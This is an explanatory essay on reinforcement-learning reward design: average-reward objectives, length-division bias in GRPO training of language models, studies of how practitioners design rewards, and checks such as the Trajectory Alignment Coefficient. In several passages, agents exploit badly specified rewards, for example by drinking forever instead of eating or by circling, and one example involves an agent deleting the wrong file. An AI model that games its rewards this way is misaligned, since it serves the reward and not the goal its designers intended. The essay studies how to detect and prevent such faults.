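Failed trips widen the gap between the two averages. Suppose a taxi delivers 95 of 100 passengers in 13 actions each and circles for 200 actions on each of the other five trips. Averaging the reward per action of each trip gives 0.53, because each failure counts as only one trip in 100. Dividing total reward by total actions gives −0.11, because the five failures make up 1,000 of the 2,235 actions. A reader who sees only "reward per action" can't tell which one the evaluator calculated. LearnDataSci must have divided the totals, because the formula reproduces its scores from the average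 penalties and trip lengths alone.

Reward per action also differs from reward per minute if some actions take longer than others. A taxi might need ten seconds to drive one square and a minute to let a passenger board. Shtossel and colleagues study such tasks and define the objective as total reward divided by total time. They argue that a learning algorithm shouldn't estimate this ratio from its whole history if rewards and durations keep changing, because old data can distort the estimate. This is a fair concern for an agent trading Bitcoin, which is one of their tests. But for a finished set of trips, dividing total reward by total time gives the taxi's average reward per minute.

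### When the task never ends

Averaging over actions is a mistake in the episodic taxi task because a taxi that finishes early does nothing with the time it saves. In a continuing task, it would pick up another passenger. If A repeated its 13-action trip for 200 actions, it would make about 15 deliveries at −19 each, for a total of about −292. B's total would be −200. Under these rewards, B is the better taxi in a continuing task because the penalties for three illegal attempts and the driving outweigh the reward for a delivery. A designer who thinks A is better should change the rewards, since average reward per action ranks the two taxis correctly under the current ones.

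In a continuing task, the long-run average reward per step is a standard objective. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards under a policy, it is

ρ = the limit of E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ]/n as n grows

Under mild conditions, the average reward per action doesn't depend on where the agent starts. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) traces the first learning algorithm for this objective to Schwartz in 1993, and cites Sutton and Barto's textbook and Mahadevan's 1996 review of its variants.

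The documentation of csuite, a collection of practice tasks, describes a continuing version of the taxi task. A new passenger appears after each delivery, and the rewards are the same as in the episodic task except that ordinary actions carry no penalty.

Even without a step cost, the taxi earns a higher average reward by delivering faster. A delivery every 10 steps earns 2 per step, a delivery every 20 steps earns 1, and driving in circles without any illegal actions earns 0. A step cost of 1 would lower all three averages by 1 and leave their order unchanged. In the episodic task, the taxi had no reason to hurry once the step cost was removed.

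Schwartz's algorithm, R-learning, makes this charge for time explicit. It resembles the Q-learning update for the taxi's table, but it doesn't discount, and it subtracts its current estimate of ρ from every reward:

new entry = old entry + α × (reward − ρ + best entry in the next situation − old entry)

At ρ = 2, an ordinary move counts as −2 and a delivery as 18. A ten-step trip adds up to 9 × (−2) + 18 = 0, which is average, and a 12-step trip to −4. An illegal attempt counts as −12, the same as six wasted moves. For a slower taxi with ρ = 1, it counts as −11, the same as 11 wasted moves. So the same penalty of 10 justifies a longer detour to avoid an illegal attempt when the average reward per action is lower.

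The long-run average also doesn't reflect a harm that happens only once. If a taxi has one crash with a penalty of 1,000 and then earns 2 per step forever, its long-run average is still 2. After a million steps, the crash has lowered the average by only 0.001. A designer who cares about such a harm needs to count it separately.

### The argument against discounting

Most algorithms for continuing tasks discount later rewards instead of maximising the average. Naik and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, argue that discounting is a conceptual mistake when a neural network controls the agent.

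With discounting, a policy has a separate value for each situation. The best policy is usually defined as the one with the highest value in every situation. Such a policy always exists if the agent can store any choice for any situation, as the taxi can with its table. A neural network usually can't represent every policy, so it may be unable to represent the best one. Of the policies it can represent, one might have a value of 50 from Red and 30 from Blue, while another has a value of 40 from Red and 45 from Blue. The definition doesn't rank either above the other.

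A designer can get a single score by weighting the situations. If the weights are based on how often the agent starts in each situation, the score depends too much on its first moments, even if the taxi will drive for years, because late rewards count for so little.

The designer could instead weight each situation by the share of time the policy spends in it. From a random moment in its working life, the taxi expects ρ at every later step, so its discounted total is

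ρ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ρ/(1 − γ)

With ρ = 2 and γ = 0.99, the total is 200. Discounting multiplies every policy's average reward by the same number, so this objective ranks policies the same way the average reward does.

Q-learning can fail to maximise the average reward if its discount factor, γ, is too low. In an example from Naik and colleagues, the agent can take +1 immediately or +2 after five steps. If both choices return it to the start after five steps, taking the +1 averages 0.2 per step and waiting averages 0.4. But if the +2 comes on the fifth step, its discounted value is 2γ⁴, so Q-learning learns to wait only when γ is above about 0.84.

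Raising γ solves this example, and in a finite task a high enough γ always leads to a policy with the best average. Naik and colleagues object that the required γ depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Many algorithms also become unstable as γ approaches 1.

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper claims too much, because a designer who chooses a fixed weighting of situations has a well-defined objective, even with discounting. They accept that this could be useful in some applications, but they consider it an extension of the usual problem because someone has to supply the weighting. Their argument is strongest for an agent that will run for a long time and may never return to its early situations.

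Average-reward methods are still used less than the argument for them would suggest. *EVAL* (2025) suggests that they were never popular because few of them worked well, and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) finds that few use deep networks. Both papers propose new average-reward methods. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the objection that discounted solutions depend on where the agent starts. A common compromise is to train the agent with discounting and judge it by its average reward, as *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) does. This works if the discount factor is close enough to 1 for the task.

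### Penalties divided by the length of an answer

Dividing by length can also cause problems inside a training algorithm. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training has to turn one reward for the whole answer into an adjustment to each token's probability. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and gives each answer a positive or negative value. It then averages over the answer's tokens, so each token in an answer of n tokens receives 1/n of that value.

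If a wrong answer has a value of −1, each token receives −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and only −0.001 when it has 1,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this favours longer answers among wrong answers and shorter ones among right answers, where each token of a shorter answer receives a larger positive value. The reward function gives every wrong answer 0 and every right answer 1, regardless of length, so checking the rewards alone would not reveal the fault.

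Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they list, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of language-model training. In that stage, programs pack text into fixed-length blocks, so the division is by a constant and does no harm.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO, also divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. With a constant of 1,000, each token in a wrong answer receives −0.001 whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. Dr. GRPO also omits division by the group's standard deviation, a step that He and colleagues later dropped so that the size of a penalty would matter.

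In a test on mathematics problems with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, answers under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with no loss of reasoning performance. Liu and colleagues argue that the division may explain part of the growth in answer length during training, which many people had taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason more deeply. Since Dr. GRPO changes two things, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

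Later evidence suggests that the size of the effect depends on the model and the algorithm. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to school mathematics problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at 212. This growth is in the predicted direction, but it is small and comes from only 100 problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect matters little in GRPO, because the updates from right and wrong answers roughly balance, but matters more in GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens.

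The division does more damage when answers to the same question vary widely in length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured this variation in two small models. In one, the standard deviation of the lengths was 110% of the mean, training with the division was unstable, and wrong answers tended to be much longer than right ones. In the other, the standard deviation was 45% of the mean, and training was stable. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that training a model to write formal proofs collapsed with the division but stayed stable when every token had equal weight.

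Giving every token equal weight gives longer answers more weight, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation*. Suppose a group has one right answer of 100 tokens, with a value of +1, and one wrong answer of 300 tokens, with a value of −1. Averaged over all 400 tokens, the right answer contributes +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75, so the penalty has three times the weight of the reward. Huang and colleagues instead average over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weight the two averages by the number of answers in each set. In this example, each average gets a weight of one half.

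They compared the three methods on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks at the end of training.

| Model and training problems | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens | Right and wrong separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
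| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The new method comes first in three of the four cases, but most of its leads over the next-best method are well under one percentage point. Huang and colleagues call the unequal weight of rewards and penalties a bias. But in the exact formula Liu and colleagues derive for improving expected reward, every token receives its answer's full value, so longer answers have more influence. The case for balancing rewards and penalties depends on whether it makes training more stable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for Dr. GRPO, which reduces bias but makes the updates noisier.

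The best choice also seems to depend on what the model has already learned. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training methods, found that weighting every token equally helped a model that had completed only its first stage of training, while averaging within each answer usually worked better for a version that had already learned to follow instructions.

A much larger study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU hours. Giving every question equal weight led to the best projected final performance, but they concluded that such choices mainly affect how quickly a model improves and have little effect on how good it eventually becomes. They measured performance by the share of problems solved, so a method could make wrong answers much longer without changing the result.

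The same choice arises for language-model agents. *ARLArena* (2026) notes that averaging within each trajectory gives less weight to every token in a long one. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file and receives the same penalty whether the run has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. The tokens of that action get a tenth as much of the penalty in the longer run.

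## How can a designer check that the rewards say what was meant?

If penalty counts or average rewards reveal bad behaviour after training, most designers change the rewards. Knox breaks this routine into four steps: write a candidate reward function, pick a learning algorithm, train a policy and, if the policy isn't right, change the rewards and repeat. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. All eight driving research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error.

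Trial and error catches faults that show up in the designer's own tests, but it can miss ones that appear only on another map, with another algorithm or after longer training.

### An agent that never eats

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards for a task called Hungry-Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had worked with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. In the task, food is in one corner of a grid and water in another, and walls block some moves. The agent has 200 steps, and at each one it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible.

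Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step matches the aim exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added shaping. They had some reason to, because a $10 bonus depended on performance over all of training, so faster learning could help them earn it.

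Participant 25 chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant gave the best situation 1 and the worst −1, and judged it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. These rewards rank single moments reasonably, but the agent adds them up. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. The best policy is then to drink forever and never eat, which earns 0.3 per step. An agent that goes for food walks nine steps at 0.3, eats for about ten steps at 1 until it gets thirsty, and walks nine steps back at −1. It earns 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if it never gets thirsty on the way to the food.

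Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants scored situations by how desirable they were, while only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. Participant 23, one of the 30%, said that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. Yet the rewards listed for this participant are 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and 1 for being neither. If the food is three steps from the water, a round trip earns about 0.71 per step, more than the 0.5 from drinking forever. If the food is nine steps away, a round trip earns 0.50 per step at best, and less on average, because the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food on 61% of its attempts.

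This explains why the arrangement of the grid mattered so much. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each participant's rewards and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as the best policy for the simple 1-or-0 rewards did. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 did. Participants got a random arrangement each time they trained an agent and tried about four reward functions on average, so many of them may rarely have seen the harder arrangement.

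### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A reward function can also be overfitted, meaning it works well in the designer's test setup but worse than an alternative in others. Booth and colleagues looked for this among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that passed in the easy arrangement. They trained three standard algorithms with every reward function these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm.

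"Clearly" meant a lead of 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of only four steps per 200-step episode. The test also did not account for the algorithm each participant had used. It therefore shows that most participants abandoned rewards that would have worked better elsewhere, but not that they did so because they were tuning to their own algorithm.

Some of the differences were far larger than four steps. Participant 20 first tried rewards of −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.1 for being only hungry, −0.1 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. With DDQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network, the agent had about 28 hunger-free steps per episode. The participant then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100 for the same states, and the agent had only 0.2. Divided by 100, the second set is close to the first, so much of the drop probably came from the size of the numbers,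 which can disrupt a neural network's learning even when it doesn't change the best policy.

In a larger experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents avoided hunger. They then changed one setting, ranked the functions again and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Agents trained with one of the reward functions had about 6 hunger-free steps per episode at 0.99 and 47 at 0.8. These differences may arise partly because the discount factor can change which policy is best. But changing the learning rate, which has no effect on which policy is best, also gave a low tau of 0.11.

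These results come from one small task, and real projects allow designers more than an hour. They still give reason to distrust comparisons between algorithms, because tuning the rewards while testing one algorithm gives it an advantage. Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward function twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm that helps it learn.

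### Faults that a designer can find by reading

Knox and colleagues' tests of collision risk are part of a list of eight checks. Most of the others require little more than reading the reward function carefully.

The first check is whether the reward function mixes shaping with the true reward. Of the 19 driving papers surveyed, 13 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. Some rewarded the car for steering straight or overtaking, and one penalised changing lanes. A lane-change penalty discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Penalising a true cost, such as fuel, can also discourage a useful manoeuvre, but with the right weight, the car saves fuel only when the saving is worth more than what it gives up. Lane changes have no right weight because changing lanes does no harm in itself.

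Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. Only two of the eight acknowledged using it, and none said which rewards were shaping. Reporting the true and shaped returns separately would have exposed some of the consequences. Suppose a car gets 10 points for arriving and 0.1 for every second near the centre of its lane. During training, its average total rises from 12 to 15, while the part from arriving falls from 9 to 7. A designer who plots only the total sees steady progress. Knox recommends plotting both to show where they diverge.

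Second, the designer can check for outcomes that the reward function leaves out or counts twice. If it rewards progress but leaves out comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. Double counting is less obvious. Suppose a collision does $5,000 of harm to other people and $2,000 of damage to the car. If the collision penalty covers all $7,000 and the reward function also charges for repairs, the car's damage counts twice and the total is $9,000. To fix this, the designer has to work out what each number includes and can then take the repairs out of the collision penalty.

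Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers' rewards. They think trial and error may explain this, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the rewards. This is an advantage of the method, though subtler loopholes can remain. They also consider trial and error appropriate when the designer is tuning separate shaping rewards, or when watching the agent changes the designer's view of which outcomes matter.

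The last check is whether the task description is complete. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. Without these details, a reader can't work out whether an agent would lose less reward by crashing early than by continuing to take step penalties. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with missing details also have more faults in their rewards, but they haven't tested this.

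### Comparing a person's ranking with the rewards

A designer who finds it hard to put numbers on outcomes may still find it easy to say which of two trips is better. Muslimani and colleagues use such judgements to calculate a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the designer calculates which trajectory in each pair has the higher return. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau called tau-b, which allows for ties:

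coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the rewards' ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the rewards' ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The taxi's returns on three trips from Blue via Yellow to Red were 8 for the direct trip, 6 for the one with an unwanted stop at Yellow, and −2 for the one with a pointless pick-up attempt. A passenger would also rank the direct trip first, but would put the pointless attempt ahead of the unwanted stop.

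| Pair | Passenger's choice | Higher return | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct trip, unwanted stop | direct trip | direct trip | yes |
| Direct trip, pointless attempt | direct trip | direct trip | yes |
| Pointless attempt, unwanted stop | pointless attempt | unwanted stop | no |

With P = 2, Q = 1 and no ties, the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If the designer adds a penalty of 8 for an unwanted stop, that trip also returns −2, so the third pair is tied under the rewards and the coefficient rises to 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. If the designer adds a penalty of 10 instead, the trip returns −4, all three pairs agree and the coefficient is 1.

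The designer needs neither a trained agent nor a correct reward function to compare with. The person can also judge gambles, such as the car in the indifference-point example that arrives on 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest. Muslimani and colleagues compare this gamble with a safe arrival, a parked car and a certain crash. The rewards in that example agree with most people on five of the six pairs but put the gamble above the parked car, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That score seems fairly good, even though the rewards favour a car that crashes on 10% of its trips. Every pair counts equally, however much is at stake, so a designer should look at the pairs where the rewards and the person disagree as well as the score.

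### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, again on Hungry-Thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert, and repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. They also reported a lower mental workload.

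This was an easy test for the coefficient. Participants chose between finished reward functions, so they could pick the one with the higher score. The expert's ranking was based on the number of hunger-free steps, which was also the measure of success. In 11 of the 12 pairs the study lists, one reward function trained agents that averaged fewer than two hunger-free steps, while the other's agents averaged about 30 to 52. Strikingly, more than half the participants did no better than chance without help, but the study doesn't show that the coefficient can separate two plausible candidates.

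Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners the harder task of setting all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All participants saw the returns that their weights gave to both landings in a sample of 15 pairs, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with these six participants' final weights landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other five participants.

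The difference is barely statistically significant, and the groups are tiny. An average of 20% with the reported standard error of 20 points would result if one of five people succeeded every time and the other four never did. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without.

The 2026 paper therefore also lets a program find the weights. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this, because it jumps when a pair changes from disagreement to agreement and is flat everywhere else, so it gives the program no direction in which to adjust. Soft-TAC, a smooth version, replaces each agreement or disagreement with

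y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the person chose the first trajectory and −1 if they chose the second, and α controls how sharply the value changes. The function tanh rises steeply around 0 and levels off near −1 and 1.

The levelling off limits the influence of mistaken judgements. Suppose α is 1 and the current rewards put the rejected trajectory ahead by 3 points. Under cross-entropy, the usual training measure for such comparisons, slightly narrowing the gap improves the measure at a rate of 0.95 per point. Under Soft-TAC the rate is 0.01, so training barely adjusts the rewards to fit that judgement. This helps if the person clicked the wrong clip, but it also makes Soft-TAC slow to correct badly wrong rewards when the person was right.

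The learned penalties depend on the judgements used to train them. For the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues trained one set of rewards on comparisons that favoured aggressive driving and another on comparisons that favoured timid driving. The weight on collisions was near 0 in the aggressive set and 2.4 in the timid set, compared with 0.5 in the game's default rewards. The timid cars had fewer collisions than cars trained on the default rewards but finished further back.

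In Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, though this difference could be due to chance. Agents trained on the simulator's hand-written rewards landed there every time. Learning rewards from comparisons is therefore most useful when nobody has already written a good reward function.

### People without training in AI

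*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) asked people without AI expertise to describe a task using either rewards or a goal, meaning a partial description of the desired end state. Participants also predicted what an agent would do under a given goal or reward function. They strongly preferred goals, but they did about equally well with both.

This doesn't contradict the Hungry-Thirsty results, because the comparison was with goals, not with experts. The tasks were also simpler, since actions had no random effects and an objective had to produce only one target behaviour from one starting point. In such a task, a designer can turn a goal into a reward function by giving a single positive reward for stopping once the goal is met, with discounting to favour meeting it sooner. The agent can't keep collecting reward without finishing, as it could in Hungry-Thirsty by staying beside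 the water for 0.3 per step. The Hungry-Thirsty rewards also had to balance two needs over 200 steps in all 12 arrangements of food and water.

Rani and colleagues also used a different standard of success. They count an objective as correct if the target behaviour is one of the best under it, even if others are equally good, so a reward of 0 for everything is correct. They call such an objective underspecified and count it separately, since an agent trained on it might do anything. The study suggests that ordinary people can use rewards in simple tasks, but an interface for harder tasks would have to show them how the rewards add up.

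### Trips that nobody compared

All these checks depend on which trajectories the designer thinks to compare. With a penalty of 10 added for an unwanted stop, the taxi's coefficient was 1. Suppose a fourth trip follows the direct route but hits a wall five times. It has 18 legal actions and returns 3, more than the trip with the pointless pick-up attempt (−2) or the one with the unwanted stop (−4). If the passenger ranks this new trip last, four of the six pairs agree and two disagree, so the coefficient falls back to 0.33 even though the rewards haven't changed.

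Larger samples don't necessarily solve this. In Hungry-Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 trajectories gave much the same ranking of reward functions as coefficients from 1,200, with an average correlation of 0.83. But all the trajectories came from one arrangement, with food and water in neighbouring corners. In Booth and colleagues' study, 25 participants passed in that kind of arrangement, but at least 11 of them had made a mistake they would have discovered only in a harder one.

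Muslimani and colleagues recommend comparing different kinds of trajectories, and they collected theirs from partly trained agents. Agents in training do many things a designer would not imagine, so training remains a good source of examples. The designer can add each surprising trajectory to the comparison and change the rewards only if they rank it wrongly. If they rank it correctly and the agent still behaves that way, the problem is in the training, and a larger penalty could make a good reward function worse.
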